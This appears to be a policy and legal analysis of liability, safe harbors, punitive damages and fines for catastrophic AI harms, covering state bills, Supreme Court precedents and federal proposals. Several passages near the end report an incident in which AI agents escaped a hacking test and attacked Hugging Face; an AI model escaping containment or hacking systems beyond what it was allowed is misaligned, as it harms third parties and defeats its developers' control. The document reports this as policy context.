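High liability might drive some companies out of AI development and leave those that most underestimate the danger, a form of what Trout calls the winner's curse. Suppose one developer believes that its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and another, with an equally dangerous model, believes the chance is 1 in 10 million. If each could lose $200 billion, the first expects to lose $20 million and the second $20,000. The first is more likely to delay its model or give up.

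Lower liability would reduce the first company's disadvantage, but only by letting both companies ignore the danger. Compulsory insurance is a better remedy, because an insurer that thought the two models equally dangerous would charge both the same premium.

Companies sometimes leave a market because of lawsuits. In the 1980s, many American parents sued over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and two of its three domestic manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress feared that children would go without vaccines, so in 1986 it created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays injured people without requiring them to prove fault. They generally have to apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer.

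That was a preventive reason for lower liability, because a child is in more danger without the vaccine than with it. The vaccine case doesn't show that the most careful manufacturers were the ones to leave. The argument applies to AI only if the world is safer with the product than without it. That is perhaps true of a system that finds security flaws before criminals do, but it is far from obvious for every frontier model.

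### Illinois SB 3444

A safe harbor protects a company that follows specified rules from some legal consequence. In the best case, it removes only a careful developer's fear that a jury will wrongly find it negligent. If the rules require too little, though, the developer has no financial reason to do more. For example, if the rules left out the $50 million precaution, a developer could skip it and still be protected.

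The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) was a bill that proposed a safe harbor from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. It covered developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than $100 million of computing, to train.

Press reports mostly left out the rest of the definition, which required the harm to come about in one of two ways. Either the model caused or materially enabled it through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model did something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. So the bill wouldn't have protected a developer whose model gave lethal medical advice to a hundred people. But the harms it covered are close to the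 ones that worry people most about advanced AI.

A developer would lose the bill's protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it also had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests at the time of release. The protocol had to summarize how the developer tests for danger, what results would worry it and what it might do about them. The bill set no minimum for how safe the model had to be, and these conditions did not require the developer to keep following its protocol after the release. A developer with such a protocol could also meet the conditions by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules for AI models, or by letting a federal agency test its models.

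Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supporting a rival bill. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company liked the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on very dangerous activities usually ignores the defendant's state of mind, so requiring intent or recklessness held companies to a very low standard. Weil thought the bill moved in the wrong direction because it gave companies nearly complete protection in exchange for very little.

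In May, OpenAI changed its position, or at least its account of it. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the liability safe harbor. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with national standards, and had said nothing about the safe harbor. OpenAI's statement for CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* was indeed about transparency and common standards, and didn't mention liability. But the safe harbor was the main thing in the bill, so people understandably took support for the bill as support for the safe harbor.

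The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that it went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. The rival bill, by then called SB 315, passed with the support of both companies. Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026) reported in July that the governor had signed it. SB 315 also has a safe harbor, but it does not protect developers from victims' claims. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, it lets a developer comply with the Illinois rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard, which must include audits at least as strict.

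### California SB 813 and proposals in Congress

California's SB 813 began with a much broader shield. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzed a draft under which the state's attorney general would license private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the certificate would give the developer, even a reckless one, a complete defense against any claim except intentional misconduct.

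The committee's analysis warned that immunity makes people less careful and forces victims to absorb losses that weren't their fault. The draft also gave certifiers a good deal of freedom, since the attorney general couldn't change their plans and they would audit their own independence from the industry. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier. If a model did significant harm, the attorney general could revoke the license of the certifier that had approved it, but the developer would keep its defense for that harm, because the defense depended on whether the model was certified when the injury happened.

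Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate expert auditors, and developers may choose whether to use them. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit followed one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so the law gives no immunity. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says the phrase is unclear but that a court might count an audit in the developer's favor.

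That is roughly how American negligence law already treats compliance with safety rules. A company can offer its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find that reasonable care required more. An audit could also count against the company if it found a danger and the company released the model anyway.

The closest proposal in Congress is Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their model in serving a client. The developer would have to publish information about the model's design and known failures and keep it up to date, and the protection wouldn't cover recklessness. The bill addresses professional mistakes more than catastrophes. Its rationale is that a doctor who knows a system's weaknesses can catch its errors, and this doesn't apply when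 the victims have never heard of the model.

The SAFETY Act of 2002, a federal law, comes closer to pairing a liability cap with a real check. The Department of Homeland Security reviews an anti-terrorism product before its maker receives protection. If the department approves the product, the maker's liability after a terrorist attack is limited to the amount of insurance the department required it to buy. SB 3444 would instead have accepted a protocol that the developer wrote for itself.

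### May a blameworthy developer pay less?

A negative retributivist can easily accept downward departures, since she objects only to punishing people more than they deserve. A limiting retributivist can accept one as long as the sanction stays within the deserved range. A positive retributivist finds them harder to accept, because she thinks letting a guilty company off is unjust in itself. She could still accept a reduced sanction if it prevented enough harm or if, as Cahill argues about immunity for witnesses, it helped the state punish a worse offender.

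Even a retributivist would give up little by accepting the aviation waiver. It excludes deliberate violations, and if inadvertent wrongdoers deserve no punishment, as Alexander and Ferzan think, then a pilot who is let off escapes no punishment he deserved. The FAA can also still record that he broke the rule, which in von Hirsch's terms expresses blame without making him suffer. Similarly, a regulator could publicly find that a developer that reported a near miss had been careless, but not fine it.

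Anyone who thinks liability should match what is deserved should worry that waiving it for prompt reporting treats equally blameworthy companies differently. Suppose two developers were equally careless, but one reported its incident on the ninth day and the other took three weeks to notice its own. The first would pay nothing and the second would pay in full. Prompt reporting may show some remorse, or it may only reflect good legal advice.

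The argument so far concerns punishment, such as a fine, which the state imposes and can waive. Compensation is different because it belongs to the victim, at least if Goldberg and Zipursky are right that tort law is about redress. A state that blocks a victim's lawsuit is therefore giving up her claim rather than its own. So a retributivist who accepts the pilot's waiver can consistently reject SB 3444, even though both exclude intentional wrongdoing.

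### What is owed to the victims?

Even without a cap on liability, the victims of a catastrophe may get nothing, because the developer can't pay. A cap with compulsory insurance could leave them better off, since $16 billion from an insurer is worth more than a right to $1 trillion that the developer doesn't have. If the catastrophe killed 77,000 people, $16 billion would come to about $208,000 for each death. That is far less than the $13 million at which American regulators value a life, but it may be more than the victims would recover from a bankrupt startup.

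In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the US Supreme Court upheld the cap on nuclear liability partly for this reason. People who lived near planned reactors argued that the cap took away their right to full compensation. The Court answered that they got a fair substitute, which included an assured fund, an easier claim and a commitment from Congress to do more if the fund ran out. The vaccine law also replaced lawsuits with a fund.

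SB 3444 offered no substitute for liability. Say a model helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed 150 people, and the developer had been negligent but not reckless. The victims' families couldn't have sued the developer, even if it could have paid them all. That would have left only the attacker, who might be dead or have no money.

If lower liability does make everyone safer, it seems unfair to leave the few who get hurt to bear the losses. Waldron thought the same about the motorist's victim and proposed a public fund. A legislature could shield developers from liability and compensate victims from taxes or from a charge on developers. Using taxes would leave developers with less reason to be careful, but a charge that rose and fell with the risk would preserve some of that incentive.

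### A shield for only the largest harms

A cap limits how much a developer owes, but SB 3444 would have eliminated a negligent developer's liability for the harms the bill covered, even if the developer was worth $200 billion.

| Harm | Ordinary liability | $20 billion cap | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $900 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
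| $1 trillion | $200 billion, all it has | $20 billion | Nothing |

This is the opposite of marginal deterrence. Once an incident had done $900 million of damage, the developer would save $900 million if the damage got slightly worse. No company would deliberately let that happen, because doing so would forfeit the shield. But in court, the developer would want to prove that its model had seriously injured a hundredth person, and the first 99 victims would have to argue that it hadn't.

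Liability does little to deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over, and nothing to deter one that would leave no courts. A defender of the bill could therefore argue that shielding developers from liability for the very largest harms sacrifices little deterrence. But the bill's protection began at $1 billion, and our developer can pay for harms between $1 billion and $200 billion, so ordinary liability should work well in that range. If a $10 million precaution would remove a 1 in 100 chance of a $5 billion harm, it would save the company $50 million in liability on average, and the company would take it. Under SB 3444, the company would not have to pay for that harm, so the precaution would save it nothing.

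The exception for recklessness would have restored some of the incentive. A developer that knew about the 1 in 100 chance and skipped a cheap precaution might well count as reckless, and would then owe the full $5 billion. But one that had never made the estimate would probably be only negligent, and owe nothing. The bill required companies to describe how they test for danger, but they would have been in a safer legal position if their tests found less.

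A liability shield could avoid most of this if developers had already paid for the expected harm of a catastrophe through Weil's punitive damages for near misses. Taking everything they owned when the catastrophe happened would then make them pay twice, so a legislature could limit liability for the catastrophe itself without weakening deterrence much, though the victims would still need a fund. SB 3444 limited liability without requiring the earlier payments.

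## What do courts and legislatures allow?

Weil's $500 million award would have to comply with the US Constitution. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take anyone's property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court treats a grossly excessive punitive award as a violation. Legislatures have more freedom, especially when the money goes to the state rather than to a victim. American states have used very little of that freedom so far, and none of their frontier AI laws allows a fine of more than $3 million for a single violation.

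### A gun and a pair of glasses

Weil's best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, an oil company, knew that Alliance owned the rights to some oil and gas in West Virginia but used a worthless deed to dispute them in the hope of paying lower royalties. The jury awarded Alliance and its partners $19,000 in actual damages and $10 million in punitive damages, more than 500 times as much, and the Court let the award stand.

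No opinion had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the leading one, thought the jury could count what the scheme would have cost its victims if it had worked. He considered estimates between $1 million and $8.3 million, and $10 million looked less extreme compared with any of them. He also repeated an example from West Virginia's highest court, in which a man fires wildly into a crowd and by luck hits only a $10 pair of glasses. Stevens thought a jury could reasonably make the man pay $10 for the glasses and thousands of dollars in punitive damages.

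This is effectively a near-miss case. If potential harm counts, a court can consider the harm that the bullets that missed could have caused, and perhaps also the $1 trillion catastrophe that didn't happen. But the man with the gun is reckless and TXO acted in bad faith, whereas Weil would also make developers pay when they had taken reasonable care.

### Single digits

Three years later, in *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down a punitive award as excessive for the first time. BMW had sold Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, a new car without telling him it had been repainted. A jury put his loss at $4,000 and added $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's highest court cut to $2 million. The Supreme Court held that even $2 million was too much and gave judges three guideposts: how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the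 plaintiff, and how it compares with the legal penalties for similar conduct. Alabama's maximum fine for this kind of deception was $2,000.

The Court allowed for higher ratios when a very bad act causes little economic loss, or when the injury is hard to detect. The second exception is close to Polinsky and Shavell's reason for having punitive damages.

Proskauer's *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003) describes how the insurer State Farm refused to settle a lawsuit against its customer Curtis Campbell for the $50,000 that his policy covered. Campbell lost and owed $185,849. State Farm eventually paid all of it, but Campbell and his wife sued the company for bad faith and fraud and won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

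The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this award too. It declined to fix a maximum ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, but said that in practice "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" would satisfy due process. It added that when the compensation is already substantial, a punitive award of the same size might be the most the Constitution allows. The Court also thought that Utah's judges had punished State Farm for business practices that had nothing to do with the Campbells. Utah's highest court later set the punitive award at about $9 million, nine times the compensation.

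Lower courts still approve higher ratios when the compensation is small. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), decided six months after *State Farm*, a Chicago motel had rented out rooms that its managers knew were full of bedbugs. Two guests each received $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 37 to 1. Judge Posner upheld the award partly because few guests would sue over bug bites, so without punitive damages the motel might profit from hiding the problem.

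*Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008) involved something much closer to a catastrophe. In 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into an Alaskan sound. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, and an appeals court halved the award. The Supreme Court cut it to $507.5 million, the same as the compensation. The Court was mainly concerned that punitive awards are unpredictable. Surveys showed that the typical punitive award was less than the compensation, so the Court took a ratio of 1 to 1 as a fair upper limit for cases like this one. It was making maritime law rather than interpreting the Constitution, so state courts don't have to follow the limit in cases on land, and Congress could change it.

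### Harm to people outside the lawsuit

The hardest precedent for Weil comes from a suit against Philip Morris by the widow of Jesse Williams, a smoker who died of lung cancer. She said the company had deceived him about the dangers of cigarettes. Her lawyer told the jurors to think about how many other Jesse Williamses there had been in Oregon. The Oregon jury awarded her $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages.

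In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a state may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. Philip Morris had no chance to defend itself against those people's claims, for example by showing that some of them knew that smoking was dangerous. The jury may still consider the danger to others when it decides how reprehensible the conduct was. Stevens, who had voted to strike down the awards against BMW and State Farm, dissented this time, writing that the distinction between considering harm to others and punishing for it eluded him.

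The majority also narrowed *TXO*, explaining that the potential harm a jury may compare with the award is the harm the plaintiff might have suffered.

Mrs. Williams kept her award in the end. Oregon's highest court upheld it again on state-law grounds alone, and the Supreme Court let that decision stand. The Court never approved the award's ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, which was about 97 to 1.

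### Could a 25 to 1 award survive?

Our developer's near miss did $20 million of damage, and Weil's formula adds 25 times that, $500 million, in punitive damages. The ratio would be lower if a court also counted harm from the catastrophe itself. It would be about 4 to 1 if the court added the $100 million of expected harm, and if it added the full $1 trillion, the award would be about 0.05% of the harm.

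*Williams* seems to rule out both, because nearly all the people in danger are not part of the lawsuit. Suppose the incident injured 200 people, and the catastrophe would have killed 77,000 of the 340 million Americans at random. If we value a life at $13 million as before, the catastrophe would have caused each of the 200 an average loss of about $2,900. Counting that loss adds less than $600,000 for all of them and lowers the ratio from 25 to about 24.

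The victims could try to bring everyone who was at risk into the lawsuit, but under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), people generally can't sue for damages in federal court over a risk that never materialized.

The remaining consideration is reprehensibility. In *State Farm*, the Court told judges to look for indifference to other people's safety, which a company showed if it saw the 1 in 10,000 estimate and skipped the $50 million precaution to save money. Judges should also look for malice, deceit and repeated misconduct. If none of these factors is present, the Court said, any punitive award is suspect. So a developer could probably get the $500 million reduced if it was reckless, or overturned entirely if it was careful.

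Whether the developer takes the precaution depends on the size of the reduction. At a ratio of 9 to 1, the punitive damages would be $180 million and the developer would pay $200 million in total. The incident has a 1 in 5 chance of happening, so the expected payment is $40 million. The developer also expects to lose $20 million in the catastrophe itself, which brings its expected loss to $60 million and makes the $50 million precaution worth buying. But $20 million in compensatory damages is substantial, and a court might well follow the Supreme Court's remark about such cases and allow only 1 to 1. The expected loss would then be $28 million, and the developer would skip the precaution.

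### Would a statute change the answer?

A statute would help in two ways. First, it can give people fair notice of how severely a state might punish them. The Court limits punitive damages because people should have that notice, according to *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, a critical essay on the case. Second, a statute can set heavy civil penalties for the same conduct, so that a judge applying the third guidepost would compare the award with those penalties instead of a $2,000 fine.

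A statute can't override the rule in *Williams*, because the rule comes from the Constitution. A law telling juries to increase damages for every American who might have died would have the same constitutional problem as the argument Mrs. Williams's lawyer made.

A legislature could avoid this by making the dangerous release itself the violation and setting what a victim can collect for it. Arkansas once took this approach to railroad overcharges, letting passengers collect between $50 and $300. Two sisters who had each paid 66 cents too much received $75 each, more than 100 times their loss. The Supreme Court upheld the payments in *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), saying that a legislature may "adjust its amount to the public wrong rather than the private injury", even if the money goes to the victim. Such a payment is unconstitutional only if it is wholly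 out of proportion to the offense and obviously unreasonable.

Federal appeals courts have used this more generous test for copyright damages in recent decades. In 2012, one court upheld an award of $222,000 against a woman who had shared 24 songs online. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the test still applies after *Gore* and *State Farm*.

Weil's formula doesn't fit the test perfectly. The Arkansas railroad could read the range in the statute, whereas a developer would have to guess what a jury might think of its model years later. A fixed sum for releasing a model without a specified precaution would be legally safer but much less sensitive to the actual risk.

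### Fines paid to the state

When the state collects the money, a different limit applies, the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. Since *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the ban has clearly bound the states as well as the federal government. The Supreme Court has held that it doesn't apply to punitive damages that go entirely to a private plaintiff. The Court left open whether it applies when the government takes a share, as Oregon did with 60 percent of Mrs. Williams's punitive damages. If part of an award went to an AI safety fund, as Weil suggests, both limits might therefore apply.

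The main case on how large a fine may be is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was legally his, and he was taking it to pay a lawful debt. The government wanted to keep all of it, although the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that taking the full amount would be "grossly disproportional to the gravity of his offense", because he had only failed to file a report and had done very little harm.

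Gross disproportion is a lenient standard, and the Court said that judgments about punishment belong first to legislatures. A fine also avoids the problem in *Williams*, because the state may act for everyone the developer endangered. So the Constitution probably leaves more room for a $500 million fine than for a $500 million award to the victims. But the offense would matter. If a statute punished the knowing release of a model that might kill 77,000 people, a court could weigh that danger as part of the offense. If it imposed the same fine for failing to file a safety report, the developer would have a stronger argument under *Bajakajian*.

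They would first have to show that the clause protects companies, which the Supreme Court has not decided. Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does.

### Three state laws

The constitutional limits on fines hardly matter to the AI laws that states have actually passed, because the fines in them are so small.

The first state law on frontier AI, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All the harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks, follow it, and report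 serious incidents. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the state legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law and cut the penalties by 90%. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

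Illinois SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Its definition of catastrophic risk is virtually identical to the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can collect penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's main new requirement is a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028.

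| Law | What counts as a catastrophe | Maximum penalty | What determines the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | $1 million per violation | Breach of a duty, and its severity |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Essentially the same | $1 million, then $3 million | Breach of a duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Essentially the same | $1 million, then $3 million | Breach of a duty |
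| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | No number of deaths or sum of money | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Breach of a duty, with a ceiling set by turnover |

In the three American laws, the catastrophe threshold determines which dangers a developer has to plan for and report, not how much it pays. A company that breaks its own safety plan faces the same maximum fine whether nothing happens or 10,000 people die. Victims can still sue under ordinary tort law.

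Suppose our developer's published plan includes the $50 million precaution, but the developer skips it. In California, the developer would save $49 million even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine of $1 million for that violation. If the plan had never mentioned the precaution, the developer would have broken no promise. A company might therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. It may still fear bad publicity, which seemed to be what motivated employers in Johnson's study of workplace safety.

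The laws may do more good by making companies report incidents. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers have 72 hours to report in Illinois and New York, compared with 15 days in California. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to connect it to its own agents, so a deadline like this might have made little difference to how soon it reported, depending on when someone there should have suspected the connection.

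### What happened to SB 1047

California's legislature passed a much harsher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as its milder successor.

SB 1047 based its largest penalties on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. A developer could have owed up to 10 percent of that cost for a first violation that hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If the computing power cost $1 billion, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

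Training cost is a rough proxy for risk, since the most expensive models tend to be the most capable. Unlike Weil's N, it is also easy to estimate. But it has the weakness that Weil saw in taxing models by size, because a penalty that grows with computing costs would punish a company that wastefully trained a harmless model more than one that cheaply trained a dangerous model.

### "Effective, proportionate and dissuasive"

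The EU's AI Act requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The European Court of Justice used this wording in 1989, in a case about Greek officials who had helped traders pass off Yugoslav maize as Greek to avoid a levy. The wording has since become standard in EU law.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The developer must then assess and mitigate the risks, so skipping our $50 million precaution could be a violation even if the company had never promised to take it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers for intentional or negligent violations. If our developer had a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, more than Weil's award.

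The ceiling follows turnover because the same fine may ruin a startup and hardly affect Google. That reason has little to do with desert on any of the three measures. Within the ceiling, the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, which sounds like von Hirsch's retrospective proportion. But the fine must also dissuade, and the Act has no rule for which aim takes priority when the two conflict. For example, a $500 million fine might be needed to make the company take the $50 million precaution, while the gravity of a small lapse might justify only $20 million.

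The European Commission's 2006 guidelines on antitrust fines let it raise the fine on a company with a particularly large turnover so that the fine still deters. This is an upward departure from what is deserved, and companies have operated under this rule for twenty years. We don't know whether the Commission will treat AI developers the same way.

Compensation is a separate matter in Europe too. A new EU directive makes manufacturers strictly liable to people injured by defective products, and it covers software, including AI. Member states have to apply it from December 9, 2026. The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products, at no less than €70 million, but the new one does not.

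### Senators and rogue agents

The Hugging Face intrusion prompted Congress to discuss liability. On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Its Republican chair, Josh Hawley, said that developers should pay for faulty products like any other manufacturer. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reported that senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced models.

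Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place despite knowing, or having reason to know, that its agent could hack. Murphy said that the heads of AI companies could go to prison.

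At the hearing, Hawley's comparison with product liability sounded like strict liability, and Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, described it that way. The bill is narrower. It makes users liable only if they are reckless, and developers only if they fail to adopt reasonable safeguards.

Most existing hacking offenses apply only if someone breaks into a computer knowingly or intentionally. Knowledge or intent is hard to prove when an AI agent picked the target itself, so the bill would fill a gap. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that the agents in a hacking test were able to hack, so the dispute would be over whether it had isolated them reasonably well.

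The reported terms add no sum for a catastrophe that might have happened, so for companies this is mostly an attempt to make them pay what they already deserve. But the prison sentences could reach an executive who never thought about the danger, because "had reason to know" is a negligence standard. Alexander and Ferzan would say that she deserves no punishment. Duff might say that it depends on why she never thought about the danger.

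### Making it easier to sue

Other bills would help victims win ordinary lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would make developers liable for defective designs and missing warnings. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* says the act would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability. This provision would help the customers of the AI legal services discussed earlier.

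Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill goes further. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), a victim wouldn't have to prove that a safer design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". This would help address Weil's complaint that nobody can identify the missing precaution when nobody knows how to make a model safe.

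On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third-party suits are important for catastrophes because the victims may never have used the model or signed anything. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

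All of these would raise the chance that a developer pays for harm it has done (p in Becker's terms), but none solves the problem of a developer that can't pay.

### Orders to stop a model

Several proposals would instead let the government intervene before harm occurs. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that defied an emergency order for 25 days could owe $500 million. Because the company could stop the fines at any time by obeying, they are more like a price for continuing than a punishment for past conduct.

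The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, but might not have covered it. The bill applies only to incidents that happen outside structured testing, and only to systems that the company offers to others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, and Broadband Breakfast cites a report that one of the models behind them was unreleased.

Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, has a much stricter trigger. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would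 have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The draft would also override some state laws.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill. Its most important restriction is the word "imminent". That is a sensible condition for a court order shutting down a company's product, but our developer's 1 in 10,000 risk would almost certainly not meet it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

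The competing bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte. It grew out of a June draft that would have required large developers to publish safety plans, follow them and submit to audits. Companies that didn't comply would have faced civil penalties and injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on that draft. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties in these areas. Trahan has since been rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

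Senate negotiators from both parties spent September discussing a "duty of care", under which developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes. The commerce secretary could ask for proof of those steps and send in auditors. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The duty resembles negligence, except that the government could check compliance before a catastrophe, rather than after one, when the company may be bankrupt and the victims may be dead.

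### The FTC and the White House

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating the AI industry. An official confirmed the investigation on September 30, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, though people often describe the inquiry as a response to that intrusion. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can put the company under an order and fine it for breaking that order.

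The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, the heads of six companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding". At the hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that a company could choose to stop being morally bound. Trump had already said that month that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute the companies.

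By early December, Congress had passed none of these bills. Democrats won both chambers in November, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) lists company liability among their plans for January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says the plans will still be hard to enact because Trump objects to anything that might slow the industry. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need dozens of Republicans like Hawley to join them.

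## How can departures be kept from becoming arbitrary?

If a legislature let courts make developers pay for catastrophes that never happened, two developers that had done the same thing might pay very different sums for no good reason. The estimate of the danger might be wrong, one jury might award much more than another on the same facts, or an official might pursue one company and not its rival. These problems need different remedies. Making juries' awards consistent, for example, would not correct a wrong estimate.

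### One incident, three awards

The $500 million award rests on an invented 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. If the chance were ten times higher or lower, Weil's formula would give these results for the same $20 million incident:

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Punitive damages | Ratio to compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $5 billion | 250 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $500 million | 25 to 1 |
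| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $50 million | 2.5 to 1 |

Although the victims and their injuries are the same in every row, a court would almost certainly strike down the first award under the constitutional limits on ratios and would probably uphold the last. The estimate also determines whether the company did anything wrong, since the $50 million precaution is well worth its cost at 1 in 1,000 but not at 1 in 100,000.

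A tenfold error is easy to make. If an analyst multiplies three chances together and puts each at a little more than twice its true value, the product is ten times too high. A mistake about the chance of the small incident would also change every award in the table.

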